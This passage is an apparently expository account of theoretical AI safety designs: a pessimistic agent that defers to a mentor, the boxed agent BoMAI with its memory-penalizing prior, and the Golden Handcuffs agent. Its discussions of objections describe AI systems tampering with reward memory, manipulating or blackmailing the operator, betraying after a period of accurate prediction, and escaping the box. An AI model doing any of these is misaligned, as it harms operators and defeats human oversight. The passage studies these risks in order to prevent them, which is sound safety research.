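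Cohen and Hutter call $Y_t = 0$ the *zero condition*, and the safety theorem relies on it. To keep it from recurring forever, the designers must keep real rewards at or above some positive level, such as 0.01. The agent's true value is then always at least 0.01. By the Merging of Top Opinions lemma, the worst-case estimate of what the agent and mentor actually do approaches the true value, so with probability 1 the zero condition occurs only finitely often. In the pair's online announcement, Cohen adds that the safety results would still hold if the designers failed to keep rewards positive, but the performance results would not.

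### Why the agent eventually matches its mentor

The main performance result is a theorem about pairs of hypotheses, which Cohen and Hutter call "Exploiting Surpasses Exploring". Take any world-model $\nu$ and mentor-model $\pi$, and write $w'$ for the weights of the mentor-models. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, w'(\pi \mid h_{<t}) > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; \liminf_{t\to\infty}\; V^{\pi^\beta}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \ge 0.$$

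If the agent never rules out a pair consisting of a world-model $\nu$ and a mentor policy $\pi$, its own policy $\pi^\beta$ eventually does at least as well in the real world as $\pi$ would do in $\nu$. The true world and the true mentor policy form such a pair, because their weights do not fade to zero. The agent's value therefore at least matches the mentor's in the limit (Cohen and Hutter's Corollary 6). This holds at every pessimism level $\beta$ below 1, so even an agent with $\beta$ close to zero has a guarantee that AIXI lacks.

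The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a pair $(\nu', \pi')$ keeps its weight, yet infinitely often gives a value more than 0.07 above what the agent's policy achieves. After some time, the worst-case value of the agent's policy is within 0.01 of its true value, so the pair's value exceeds the worst-case value by at least 0.06. Each time this happens, the agent has some fixed positive chance of drawing that pair along with sufficiently small noise, so it asks the mentor with at least that probability.

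The mentor-model $\pi'$ can keep its weight through all these queries only if it predicts the mentor's choices more and more accurately. So when the mentor acts, it does roughly what $\pi'$ would do. The agent's actual behavior then includes the first step of $\pi'$ with a fixed positive probability, and all the plausible world-models become accurate about what that step leads to. ($\nu'$ may be outside the plausible set, so the proof uses a larger set that is certain to contain it.)

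Now consider the plan of following $\pi'$ for one step and then returning to the agent's own policy. The agent could have chosen this plan but did not, so the plan's worst-case value is no higher than that of its own policy. Since $\nu'$ is now accurate about this plan, the plan's value under $\nu'$ cannot be much higher either. The advantage of $\pi'$ under $\nu'$ must therefore come almost entirely from later steps. The proof shows that, with positive probability, the pair still has an advantage of at least 0.02 after the first step. The agent is then likely enough to ask again, and the same reasoning applies to the first two steps of $\pi'$, then the first three, and so on.

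Each round pushes the supposed advantage further into the future, where discounting shrinks it. An advantage that begins only after $k$ steps is worth at most $\gamma^k$, but the proof requires it to stay at 0.03 or more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound falls to about 0.028 at $k = 34$, so the supposed pair cannot exist.

Corollary 7, which states that the query probability tends to zero, follows from the same theorem. In the limit, some finite set of pairs holds all but 1 percent of the posterior weight, so draws from outside the set eventually add at most about 1 percent to the query probability. For pairs inside the set, the margin $X_t - Y_t$ shrinks to zero or below, so the chance that the noise is smaller than the margin goes to zero. The same argument works for any share smaller than 1 percent, so the total query probability must go to zero. Unlike the proofs for BoMAI and Mentee, this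 one does not require a finite-entropy prior.

### Why there is no rate

The proof requires some events to have a positive probability, however small, because there are infinitely many opportunities for them to occur. In the example with 34 steps, let the weights of $\nu'$ and $\pi'$ never fall below 0.1, and let the noise be uniform on $(0, 2]$. The probability that the proof guarantees for 34 consecutive steps of $\pi'$ is then

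$$\left(\frac{0.1 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.005}{2}\right)^{34} \approx 3 \times 10^{-157}.$$

The true probability may be much higher, but a proof using bounds like this cannot give a useful date. The lowest weights the hypotheses will ever have are also unknown in advance.

Cohen and Hutter say they would have liked to prove finite bounds, but they know of none on agents' performance in general environments, except bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behavior. Traps rule out bounds on regret. BoMAI's theorem is only a limited exception, because it bounds the query probabilities but not how long BoMAI takes to match the mentor.

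The Merging of Top Opinions lemma is a further obstacle. It covers predictions about the entire infinite future, and Ebtekar and Cohen, crediting the 2020 paper, note that confidence in such predictions can grow more slowly than any computable function. Before step $N$, no evidence can count against a world-model that matches the truth until then and gives zero reward afterwards. Some enormous values of $N$, such as $10^{10^{10}}$, have very short descriptions, so a universal prior gives substantial weight to world-models that use them. The largest $N$ that a program of a given length can specify grows faster than any computable function of that length. Discounting makes events that distant almost irrelevant to the agent's value, but the lemma still covers them. Ebtekar and Cohen obtain their finite-time bound partly by relying on predictions about the near future, which usually become reliable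 much sooner.

### What a low query rate can hide

People who watched one of these agents ask less and less might conclude that it had learned to save its questions for the moments that matter. The theorems do not support this. A less pessimistic agent on the same road shows the problem. With $\beta = 0.90$, the agent takes the shortcut, which has a worst-case value of 0.8. The only draw that can prompt a query is the shortcut mentor-model with world-model A, whose margin is 0.1. The query probability is

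$$0.5 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 0.05 = 0.02,$$

less than a third of the 0.0675 at $\beta = 0.96$. If C is true, the less pessimistic agent asks less often and is about to lose everything, while the more pessimistic one asks more often and is safe on the road. The rule compares possible earnings according to the agent's own beliefs. An agent that wrongly dismisses a danger has no reason to ask about it.

BoMAI has a similar blind spot, because it calculates its expected information gain from its own posterior. A world-model with a weight of one in a million adds very little to the expected gain, even if it is true and the mentor would prove it at once. The finite-information argument shows that such errors cannot last forever in situations that keep coming up under the mentor, but it gives no protection in an emergency that occurs only once.

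Queries can also be important even when they are rare. In the coin-flip example, the pessimistic agent asks less and less, yet with $\beta$ close enough to 1 the mentor probably makes the decisive toss. Cohen and Hutter remark that the mentor acts with diminishing probability, which is true of any given step, but the safety theorem depends on the mentor being available whenever the zero condition holds, however late. Designers who dismiss BoMAI's mentor once BoMAI performs well enough lose only the guarantee of further improvement. If they dismissed the pessimistic agent's mentor because it had hardly any work left, no mentor could choose when every plan had a worst-case value of zero, and the guarantee about unprecedented events would no longer hold.

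## The boxed agent that learns not to seek outside power

BoMAI's safety depends on where its computer is, though its query rule and its guarantee of matching the mentor do not. The pessimistic agent avoids reward tampering because tampering has no precedent. Cohen and colleagues instead put BoMAI in a setting where power over the outside world cannot raise the reward it is maximizing. They then had to make sure the agent would come to believe this, which was harder.

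### The room and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who is not the mentor. At each step BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI's objective is the undiscounted sum of the rewards in the current episode.

The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 and an empty reply for every remaining step before the door opens. For example, if the operator leaves after step 60 of a 100-step episode, BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each of the last 40 steps. Each episode also has a time limit, and the next one begins when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

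An automatic system could replace the operator for tasks that a program can grade. Cohen and colleagues include a person because nobody knows how to write a program that grades, say, a research agenda. They stress that the operator's presence is not a safety measure.

Suppose BoMAI thinks of a plan to take over the world. It can act only by printing text, so the plan has to work through the operator, who can do nothing outside until the door opens. By then, every reward that BoMAI cares about in this episode has either been given by the operator or set to 0 by the door rule. The plan therefore cannot increase BoMAI's total reward, and neither can a more modest plan to acquire money or allies.

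The argument depends on both the box and the short horizon. AIXI in the same room would have a reason to recruit the operator, because it also counts rewards after the door opens. An agent with BoMAI's objective but an internet connection might gain control of its reward before the episode ended. Cohen and colleagues describe BoMAI, which has both restrictions, as an exception to Steve Omohundro's thesis that an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek power. BoMAI still has a reason to seek influence inside the room, which in practice means influence over the operator.

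### A hypothesis about the computer's memory

The causal argument applies to the actual room, but BoMAI plans with whichever world-model has the most posterior weight. Cohen and colleagues noticed a hypothesis that fits all the data and gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world. The computer stores each reward in its memory, which somebody could alter after the episode. One world-model, the entry model, equates the reward for a step with the number the operator enters. Another, the memory model, equates it with the number the computer's memory holds for that step at some later time, such as a year afterwards.

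As long as nobody has altered the memory, the two numbers are the same, so the data cannot change the ratio of the two models' weights. If the memory model started with even 1 percent more weight than the entry model, and no other world-model had more, BoMAI would plan as if the memory model were certainly true. Its best plan might then be to trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that eventually puts a higher number in the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with "nice" properties does not guarantee that an agent in that situation will behave nicely.

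Cohen presented an early version of the design online and paid $365 in prizes for useful comments, which are collected under the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). Of that, $325 went to Wei Dai, known for work on digital money and decision theory, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One commenter described a model related to the memory model, in which BoMAI's reward is whatever a randomly chosen copy of BoMAI receives. An agent that believed this would have a reason to get people to run many copies and reward them well. Cohen replied that doing so would also require the operator to leave the room, so a fix for the memory model should work here too.

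### A prior that charges for memory

The solution is a prior that gives the entry model more initial weight. Each of BoMAI's world-models is a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite number of internal states and tapes it can read and write. The machine reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and it writes observations and rewards to an output tape. It does its calculations on two more tapes, one unlimited and the other with only $\ell$ cells, each of which holds one bit.

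During an episode, the machine can read actions and write rewards, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape, so nearly everything it keeps track of must fit in the $\ell$ cells. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape but cannot write any output.

The entry model suits this arrangement because the machine can put off simulating the outside world until the episode is over, in effect treating it as frozen. During the episode it only has to simulate the sealed room, which can be in only finitely many states and so needs only a finite number of cells. Under the memory model, the machine has to write each reward during the episode, and that reward depends on what will happen outside afterwards. It must therefore work out those later events while it has only the short tape, which should require more cells.

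The prior charges for the cells. Write $S$ for the number of internal states of the machine and $N_S$ for the number of different machines with that many states. Then

$$w(\nu) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\; b^{\,\ell + \log_2 S},$$

where $b$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. (The papers call it β, but it has nothing to do with the pessimism level.) Cohen and colleagues call the exponent the *space* of the world-model. It includes the internal states because a machine could use them as memory, and doubling their number is as good as adding one cell. In the 2020 conference version, Cohen and colleagues penalized only the length of the tape. The fraction in front divides the weight among the machines in a way that keeps the entropy of the prior finite, which BoMAI's query rule requires.

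Suppose the entry model needs 1,000 cells, the memory model needs 1,020, and the two are otherwise equal. With $b = 0.5$, the memory model starts with about a millionth of the entry model's weight. With $b = 0.99$, it starts with 82 percent, and a slightly simpler program could easily make up the difference. The designers therefore need a small $b$, which penalizes extra cells severely.

### Benign world-models

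To prove that the repair works, Cohen and colleagues define the world-models they want BoMAI to use. A *feature* is any quantity between 0 and 1 that the state of the real world determines, such as the number the operator last entered. A world-model *models* a feature if its rewards have the same probabilities as that feature has in the real world, for every possible sequence of actions. An agent that maximizes reward in such a world-model is in effect maximizing the feature.

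A world-model is *benign* if it models some feature whose value in an episode is not causally affected by outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. The entry model is benign, but the memory model is not, because the memory's contents next year may depend on what the operator did outside after reading BoMAI's text. A world-model that corresponds to nothing recognizable also counts as non-benign.

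Cohen and colleagues leave aside the question of what the state of the real world is, and they admit that making these definitions mathematically precise would be an enormous project. A literal reading also seems too lenient. In a deterministic world, the present state already determines what the memory will hold in a year, so a contrived feature of the present state could match the memory's later contents exactly, and the memory model might pass as benign. The definition needs to restrict which quantities count as features.

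### From the assumption to the theorem

The safety theorem relies on prior support and one new premise, the *Space Requirements Assumption*. Call a world-model $\varepsilon$-accurate if its predictions about the whole future, given how BoMAI and its mentor actually behave, are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in total variation distance. The assumption is that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, with probability 1, every non-benign, $\varepsilon$-accurate world-model uses more space than the true world $\mu$.

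The *Eventual Benignity* theorem follows. If $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is BoMAI's most probable world-model at the start of episode $i$, then

$$\lim_{b \to 0}\; P\bigl[\text{from some episode on, } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is always benign}\bigr] = 1.$$

The first step of the proof shows that a severe penalty keeps out world-models that use more space than $\mu$. Let $\rho$ be the weighted average of all these world-models. If $\mu$ is true, the chance that $\rho$ infinitely often gives the history at least $c$ times the probability that $\mu$ does is at most $1/c$. As $b$ shrinks, the combined prior weight of these world-models shrinks toward zero relative to that of $\mu$, so they would need an ever larger $c$ to overtake it. No single one can have more weight than all of them together, so the probability that BoMAI's top world-model eventually always uses at most as much space as $\mu$ approaches 1.

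The second step is Hutter's 2009 result on prediction, which implies that, with probability 1, the top world-model eventually becomes $\varepsilon$-accurate and stays so. If the top world-model were non-benign infinitely often, it would be non-benign in some episode late enough for both steps to have taken effect. In that episode it would be both $\varepsilon$-accurate and non-benign, so by assumption it would use more space than $\mu$, which contradicts the first step.

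Doob's inequality, which Cohen and Hutter used for the pessimistic agent, makes the first step stronger than the paper states. With probability at least $1-1/c$, the probability under the average $\rho$ never reaches $c$ times the probability under $\mu$. World-models that need too much space are therefore likely to stay out of first place from the first episode onward. Accuracy takes longer, and the theorem does not bound how long.

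A severe penalty also delays accuracy. Suppose, as a simplified version of the 2020 prior, that the true world's machine has a weight of $2^{-100}$ before the space penalty. The first step then guarantees a failure probability of at most 1 percent if $b$ is about $8 \times 10^{-33}$. At that value, it takes 107 bits of evidence to offset the penalty for each extra cell. A world-model that needs a million more cells than a cruder one must therefore predict better by 107 million bits before BoMAI will use it. An operator who types 40 words a minute for eight hours produces about 115,000 characters. At roughly one bit per character for English, typing the required evidence would take more than 900 such days. A million cells hold only 125 kilobytes, which is surely far too little for a good simulation of a person.

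### Is the assumption true?

Cohen and colleagues justify the assumption with the intuition that simulating the room and the outside world should take more memory than simulating the room alone. But the assumption compares a slightly inaccurate non-benign world-model with a perfectly accurate one. A world-model that simplified the room a little might save enough memory to hold a rough simulation of the outside world. The assumption requires that these savings are never enough once $\varepsilon$ is sufficiently small.

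Joe Collman and David Krueger raised another difficulty in the forum discussion. To predict the operator's replies, a world-model has to represent what the operator is thinking, including their thoughts about what they will do after they leave. A good simulation of the room therefore already contains a small simulation of the outside future, which a non-benign world-model could reuse. The early design penalized computing time instead of memory, but the objection applies to both. Cohen replied that an operator will not imagine everything outside that affects later episodes, so the non-benign model would still incur some extra penalty. Krueger worried that once world-models are only approximately accurate, this penalty may be too small to determine which model the agent favors.

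Cohen and colleagues took their evidence from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning problems with a public leaderboard. From the agents that scored above the median on each problem, they selected the one with the narrowest neural network. They used the width of the network's widest hidden layer as a stand-in for memory, and measured each problem by the number of variables that describe its state. They excluded problems where the agent sees raw pixels, which left ten.

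| Environment | State variables | Smallest above-median network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width clearly tends to rise with the number of variables, but only loosely. The two bipedal walkers have the same number of state variables, but one's network is four times as wide as the other's.

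The comparison also tests something different from the assumption. Several of the listed programs use methods such as deep Q-learning, which train a network to choose or rate actions without predicting what the world will do next, so their networks are not world-models. The programs' designers picked the network widths by hand, often as round numbers like 64 or 128, and had little reason to find the smallest width that would work. The ten problems are mostly unrelated, whereas the assumption concerns one environment that contains another. Cohen and colleagues name a comparison of such nested environments as the next step, and say they had found no existing data on it. Even a perfect trend would describe typical programs, while the assumption covers every accurate program, however ingenious. Cohen and colleagues present the exercise as a sign that people can test the assumption, and do not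 claim to settle it.

### Before the limit

"Asymptotically unambitious" means that BoMAI eventually has no use for outside power. Cohen suspects this is true for its whole lifetime, but the argument is informal. BoMAI should learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this in early episodes. It never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn what the door does long before it knows enough about that world to make elaborate plans involving it.

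This corrects the simple mistake of expecting rewards after the operator leaves, but it helps less against the memory model. That world-model also predicts zeros after the door opens, as long as nobody alters the memory, so no number of demonstrations would be evidence against it.

Christiano asked why Cohen needed special machinery for the memory model if the result was only asymptotic. Whenever a false world-model leads BoMAI to take an action whose outcome the false model and the true one predict differently, the false model predicts worse and tends to lose weight. That can happen only finitely many times. After enough failed attempts at tampering, an agent with an ordinary prior would also stop trying, provided that none of them did irreversible damage. Cohen answered that the aim was a proof that did not rely on dangerous trial and error, in which BoMAI comes to predict correctly what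 tampering would achieve without ever testing it. Christiano replied that this aim was reasonable but went beyond what the theorem proved, and he doubted that the design achieved it, since other hypotheses might cause the same trouble as the memory model.

Cohen considered having the mentor lead all the early episodes. This would not fully close the gap, because some of BoMAI's errors concern its own behavior, and it can correct those only by acting. Cohen argued that BoMAI would be dangerous during this period only if it were confused, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. Cohen could not think of a plausible example of a dangerous early world-model, but gave that little weight because it had taken Cohen months to notice the memory model.

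Dai won the largest prize, $120, for suggesting that a short program could simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might realize that their predictions guide an agent in another world. They could predict accurately for long enough that the program gains weight, then make false predictions that lead BoMAI to print text that serves their own ends. Cohen first answered that a program that predicts well and then switches to false predictions must be slower than one that only predicts well. Dai replied that it could still be shorter, because describing a universe in which something intelligent works out how to predict a human operator may take fewer bits than describing the method itself. Christiano noted that the theorem is consistent with any finite number of such betrayals.

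Christiano also found a flaw in the original prior that made this worse. The prior penalized the time a world-model took to run, but not the work of writing the world-model down. Christiano assumed that a faithful simulation of the physics would take at least $10^{15}$ steps per episode. A rival world-model could avoid most of that penalty by using a precomputed table of predictions for the first $N$ episodes. The time penalty would then have no effect until $N$ was too large for any program shorter than about a trillion bits to specify. Cohen put the chance that scheming beings would dominate such a prior at about one in five, conceded that this was far too high, and changed the prior.

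The published prior penalizes memory use during episodes but not computation between them. A simulated civilization could therefore think indefinitely on the unlimited tape and would only have to fit its conclusions onto the bounded tape. This matters for Rohin Shah's example of a world-model that never has to make a false prediction BoMAI could catch. The model predicts the true reward for anything the mentor might print and for one other text that it favors, whose true reward is at least as high. It predicts zero for everything else. BoMAI prints the favored text, receives the predicted reward and never learns the true rewards of the alternatives. Cohen replied that if the model chooses the favored text for its outside effects, the model's rewards depend on outside events, so the assumption excludes it. But a two-phase machine that could guess the operator's next question might choose the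 text between episodes and carry only that text onto the bounded tape. Its rewards would then depend only on the text and the number the operator enters, so it could count as benign.

### The room and the computer

The theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the causal argument assumes that nothing leaves the room early. Cohen and colleagues specify a formally verified operating system with no outside connection. They sketch a room built from nested glass and concrete boxes, with near-vacuum between them and an outer cage that blocks electromagnetic signals. The operator sits in the innermost box, cannot touch the hardware, and types by interrupting beams of light. If a seal breaks, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, killing the operator. They judge that the operator's risk is much smaller than a coal miner's and that a nation or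 a large company could afford the system.

They argue that this room would block every known way for information to travel. One commenter on the forum would not trust such a box with a superintelligent system, which might understand physics better than its designers do. Cohen replied by treating the list of known channels as an explicit premise and considered the list very likely to be complete. That is a fair way to state the claim, but the guarantee still depends on a piece of physics that the agent may be able to judge better than the people relying on the guarantee.

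The same commenter thought the real protection was that BoMAI will not try anything harder, such as breaking out, as long as manipulating the operator is the easiest way to get full reward. On this view, training operators to resist manipulation would make the system more dangerous. Cohen disagreed and held that BoMAI is safe because it has no goals outside the room, which is true if and only if the box is secure. If the box has a weakness, though, the commenter's point about incentives seems right.

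### The operator and the answers

BoMAI gets reward for convincing the operator, so being correct helps only as far as the operator can tell. Dai pointed out that the reward can favor a harmful answer. Suppose the operator describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because an operator who leaves for the hospital ends the episode and its rewards. Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single total reward, so that BoMAI would gain nothing by prolonging the episode.

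Dai thought it more than 90% likely that, with long enough episodes and answers, BoMAI's best strategy would be something like hypnosis, such as persuading the operator of a world view in which BoMAI deserves the highest reward. Dai worried less that such an operator would seize power than that the operator would spread bad but very persuasive ideas, which could do lasting harm even though BoMAI had not aimed at it. Cohen thought an outcome as unusual as a global catastrophe was unlikely unless something was optimizing for it. Cohen also proposed adding a second person who watches the operator and can end the episode. Dai objected that each round of repairs gives the agent another chance to find a catastrophic form of manipulation. The original post had called the agent "benign", but Cohen changed the word in the title to "unambitious" after Dai objected that "benign" promised too much.

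Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail the more serious concern. BoMAI's objective does not depend on what happens outside, so it would have no reason to call off a threat of damage there. They answer that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works against an open threat, because the operator knows about it, but an operator who has unknowingly agreed to do something harmful would not know to refrain.

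Cohen and colleagues recommend trial and error for answers that are merely wrong, because they think such mistakes would not be catastrophic. If a proposal is faulty, the operators learn something about the problem. They can then ask for a new proposal and, in the next episode, for the best argument that it will fail. Dai noted that this argument may be just as misleading as the proposal, so the operators would need an argument against it too, and the number of possible exchanges grows exponentially. Christiano argued that people who rely on answers that look good to them may fall behind others whose AI advisers are less restricted.

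The design also does not limit what people do with BoMAI's text once they carry it outside. The theorem implies that BoMAI will not choose its words for their effects on the world. But any useful answer will have such effects, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will be good. Another commenter expected the system's owners to remove the restrictions to get more out of it. Cohen doubted that owners would do this if they believed the restrictions were preventing a catastrophe.

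### Two variants

Cohen and colleagues describe two variants meant to produce correct answers instead of convincing ones. One puts a debate in the box. In *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, two AI systems argue over a yes-or-no question and a human judge decides. One system gets reward if the judge says yes, and the other if the judge says no. Irving and colleagues hope that a false argument will rarely survive an intelligent opponent. But without a box, either debater has a reason to gain power outside and settle the debate by force. Cohen and colleagues would seal both debaters and the judge in the room, and make both debaters lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

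Dai, who had suggested boxing the debate, saw a problem with the judging. A losing debater can claim that the other is manipulating the judge, who must then stop reading. Reading on is dangerous if the claim is true, but stopping silences the honest debater if it is false. Cohen suggested giving a debater who makes this claim a 25 percent chance of winning. Dai replied that a manipulator who was caught would still win 75 percent of the time. Both saw that debate depends on manipulation being harder to carry out than to expose, and neither knew how to check this without trying it on a person.

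The other variant uses no reward and is designed to improve the operator's forecasting. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of some event and enters a probability $c$ that it will happen. BoMAI chooses its text to maximize the expected value of a score, which is $\log c$ if the event happens and $\log(1-c)$ if it does not. If BoMAI assigns the event a probability of 0.8, then with natural logarithms the expected score is −0.69 when the operator enters 0.5, −0.50 (the best possible) when the operator enters 0.8, and −0.93 when the operator enters 0.99. BoMAI therefore scores better by leaving the operator ignorant than by making the operator this overconfident.

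BoMAI might still try to improve its score by making the forecasts come true. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues have it predict the record of outcomes as a sequence that its actions cannot affect, so it finds no way to rig the record. But it may not answer the question the operator asked. In the forum discussion, Cohen imagined asking such a system how to cure cancer and getting a lesson in economics, because that would improve the operator's forecasts more. Choosing events related to the question would help. The variant would still need the box, because outside it the agent would have a reason to replace the operator with a better forecaster.

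## Pessimism from an enlarged reward range: the Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, published in April 2026, acts in the open world rather than in a box and relies on mentors to explore, like the pessimistic agent. But its caution comes from an ordinary average over world-models instead of a worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also covers world-models in which rewards fall as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designers choose. The name refers to benefits so generous that an employee can't afford to leave. Similarly, an agent that has seen only good rewards, and believes terrible ones are possible, has a strong reason to stay with what it knows.

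### More to lose than to gain

Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step and $L$ is 1,000. The best possible discovery would raise its reward to 1, a gain of 0.4, while the worst would lower it to −1,000, a loss of 1,000.6. The agent will therefore take the risk only if it thinks the best outcome is at least about 2,500 times as likely as the worst.

In the earlier choice between a familiar road and an untried shortcut, let world-model C, with its weight of 5 percent, now predict a reward of $-L$ at every step on the shortcut instead of 0. The shortcut's expected value is then

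$$0.80 \cdot 0.9 + 0.15 \cdot 0.8 - 0.05 \cdot L = 0.84 - 0.05\,L.$$

The road is worth 0.6, so the agent prefers it to the shortcut once $L$ exceeds 4.8. If the road closes and only the shortcut remains, an agent with $L = 10$ takes the shortcut, which has an expected value of 0.34. With $L = 40$, the shortcut's expected value is −1.16, which is below the threshold of −1, so the agent hands over to a mentor.

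C's weight now has a gradual effect, unlike with the pessimistic agent. If C's weight were 0.1 percent, $L$ would have to exceed about 283 before the agent preferred the road.

The agent's planner is AIXI with an unusual reward scale. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, does not change which policy maximizes expected reward, as long as no world-model lets the world end. When $L = 1{,}000$, rescaling the range from $[-L, 1]$ to $[0, 1]$ puts every real reward between 0.999 and 1. Designers could therefore get much the same behavior from AIXI by never giving it a reward below 0.999.

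### When the agent yields

Ebtekar and Cohen call the agent's own planner the *optimizing policy*. It takes the action with the highest expected value under the mixture $\xi$ of all world-models, and it plans as if it would stay in control forever. Write $V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$ for this highest value. The full agent also has one or more mentors, each with a fixed chance of selection. At step $t$ it works as follows:

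1. If a mentor is in the middle of a *rollout*, a spell of several steps in control, that mentor picks the action.
2. Otherwise, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, the agent draws a mentor at random, who takes over for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.
3. Otherwise, if $V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \le -1$, a mentor picks the action. This condition is the *safety trigger*.
4. Otherwise, the optimizing policy picks the action.

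The rollouts let the agent learn what its mentors can achieve. Starting them more often teaches it faster but uses more steps. With a starting probability of $t^{-a}$, rollouts take roughly $T^{1-a}$ of the first $T$ steps, while the term in the performance bound for what the agent still has to learn about its mentors grows like $T^{2a}$. The two grow at the same rate when $a = 1/3$, apart from logarithms. Rollouts also lengthen over time, so what happens after they end matters less and less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a rollout at step one million lasts 230 steps, and the future beyond it carries 10 percent of the discounted weight. At step $10^{12}$, a rollout lasts 461 steps, and the future beyond it carries 1 percent.

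The trigger makes the agent hand over to the mentor when its own forecast is far too pessimistic. No real reward is below 0, so no real value is either, and a predicted value of −1 is always too low by at least 1. Such forecasts must become rare as the agent learns.

### Stopping complexity

Ebtekar and Cohen measure how novel a moment is by the length of the shortest instruction that picks it out, and they use this measure to say when the trigger must hold. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017) explain the idea in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* with directions for a driver. "Take the $N$th exit" needs about $\log N$ bits. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" is short no matter how far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver would have to know what lies ahead.

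The *stopping complexity* $K_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from a one-way tape and halts after reading exactly $h_{<t}$. If every step of the history looks the same, the program has to specify the step number, which takes many bits for most large numbers. But a program that halts when an alarm first sounds may be short even if that happens after a billion steps.

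The concept comes from *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016), which aims for a theory of prediction without statistical assumptions. The paper starts from Karl Popper's view that the content of a scientific law lies in what it forbids. It defines a law of nature as a set of finite sequences of observations that would refute it. A program must be able to list the set, and no sequence in it may extend another. The sequences at which a stopping program halts form such a set. A low stopping complexity therefore means that a simple law that had held for the agent's entire life has just failed.

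Such moments must be rare, because a program can halt at only one point in a given history. Fewer than $2^n$ points in that history can therefore have a stopping complexity below $n$. For $n = 10$, that is fewer than 1,024 points, however long the agent runs.

The safety theorem uses a closely related quantity, the *stopping probability*, which counts every program that halts at the right point:

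$$M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{p\,:\,p \text{ halts after reading exactly } h_{<t}} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. This is the chance that a program made of random coin flips would halt exactly here. It is at least $2^{-K_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})}$, and it adds up to at most 1 over all the points in a life.

### The safety theorem

Ebtekar and Cohen's Theorem 5 states that there is a fixed program $i$ such that the safety trigger holds whenever

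$$M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}) \ge \frac{2^{|i|+1}}{L+1}.$$

The optimizing policy then does not act. When it does act, it chooses an action $a_t$ for which $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}a_t)$ is below the same threshold.

The proof uses the fact that the universal prior is equivalent to feeding random bits to a universal computer and letting it produce the world's responses. Some of these random strings begin with $i$, which acts as a wrapper around a simulator program and a stopping program. The wrapper passes on the simulator's observations and rewards until the stopping program halts, after which the reward is always $-L$.

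A share $2^{-|i|}$ of all random strings begins with the wrapper. The simulators in these strings are themselves random programs, so they reproduce the agent's history with the same probability as the whole mixture. Independently of that, a share $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$ of the stopping programs halts exactly now. Given the history, the mixture therefore assigns "reward $-L$ from now on" a probability of at least

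$$q = 2^{-|i|} M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}).$$

If that happens, the value is $-L$ whatever the agent does, and otherwise it is at most 1. So

$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \le (1-q)\cdot 1 + q \cdot (-L) = 1 - (L+1)\,q,$$

which is −1 or lower if $q$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 1{,}000$, a probability of 0.2 percent is enough. This proves the first claim. The same calculation works just after an action, with $h_{<t}a_t$ in place of $h_{<t}$. If the optimizing policy is acting, the trigger is off, so its chosen action has a value above −1, and $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}a_t)$ must be below the threshold.

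This argument doesn't use the true world $\mu$. Cohen and Hutter's proof relied on a copy of the true world, which could drop out of the plausible set if the evidence was misleading. Ebtekar and Cohen's wrapper copies the entire mixture, so the wrapper's share of the posterior doesn't depend on how well any single world-model predicts. The conclusion is therefore certain rather than highly probable. It would hold even if the agent's hypotheses didn't include the true world, provided that the mixture gave the actual history a positive probability.

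### First occurrences and repeats

Corollary 6 applies the theorem to events. Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that decides whether a history belongs to the event $E$. A program that halts the $n$th time $E$ happens needs this many bits, plus roughly $\log n + 2\log\log(n+1)$ bits to specify $n$. If the optimizing policy causes the $n$th occurrence, it follows that

$$n\,\bigl(\log(n+1)\bigr)^2 > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C},$$

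with logarithms to base 2 and a constant $C$ that does not depend on $E$, $L$, $n$ or the history. For $n=1$ the left side is 1. So if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, the optimizing policy never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so.

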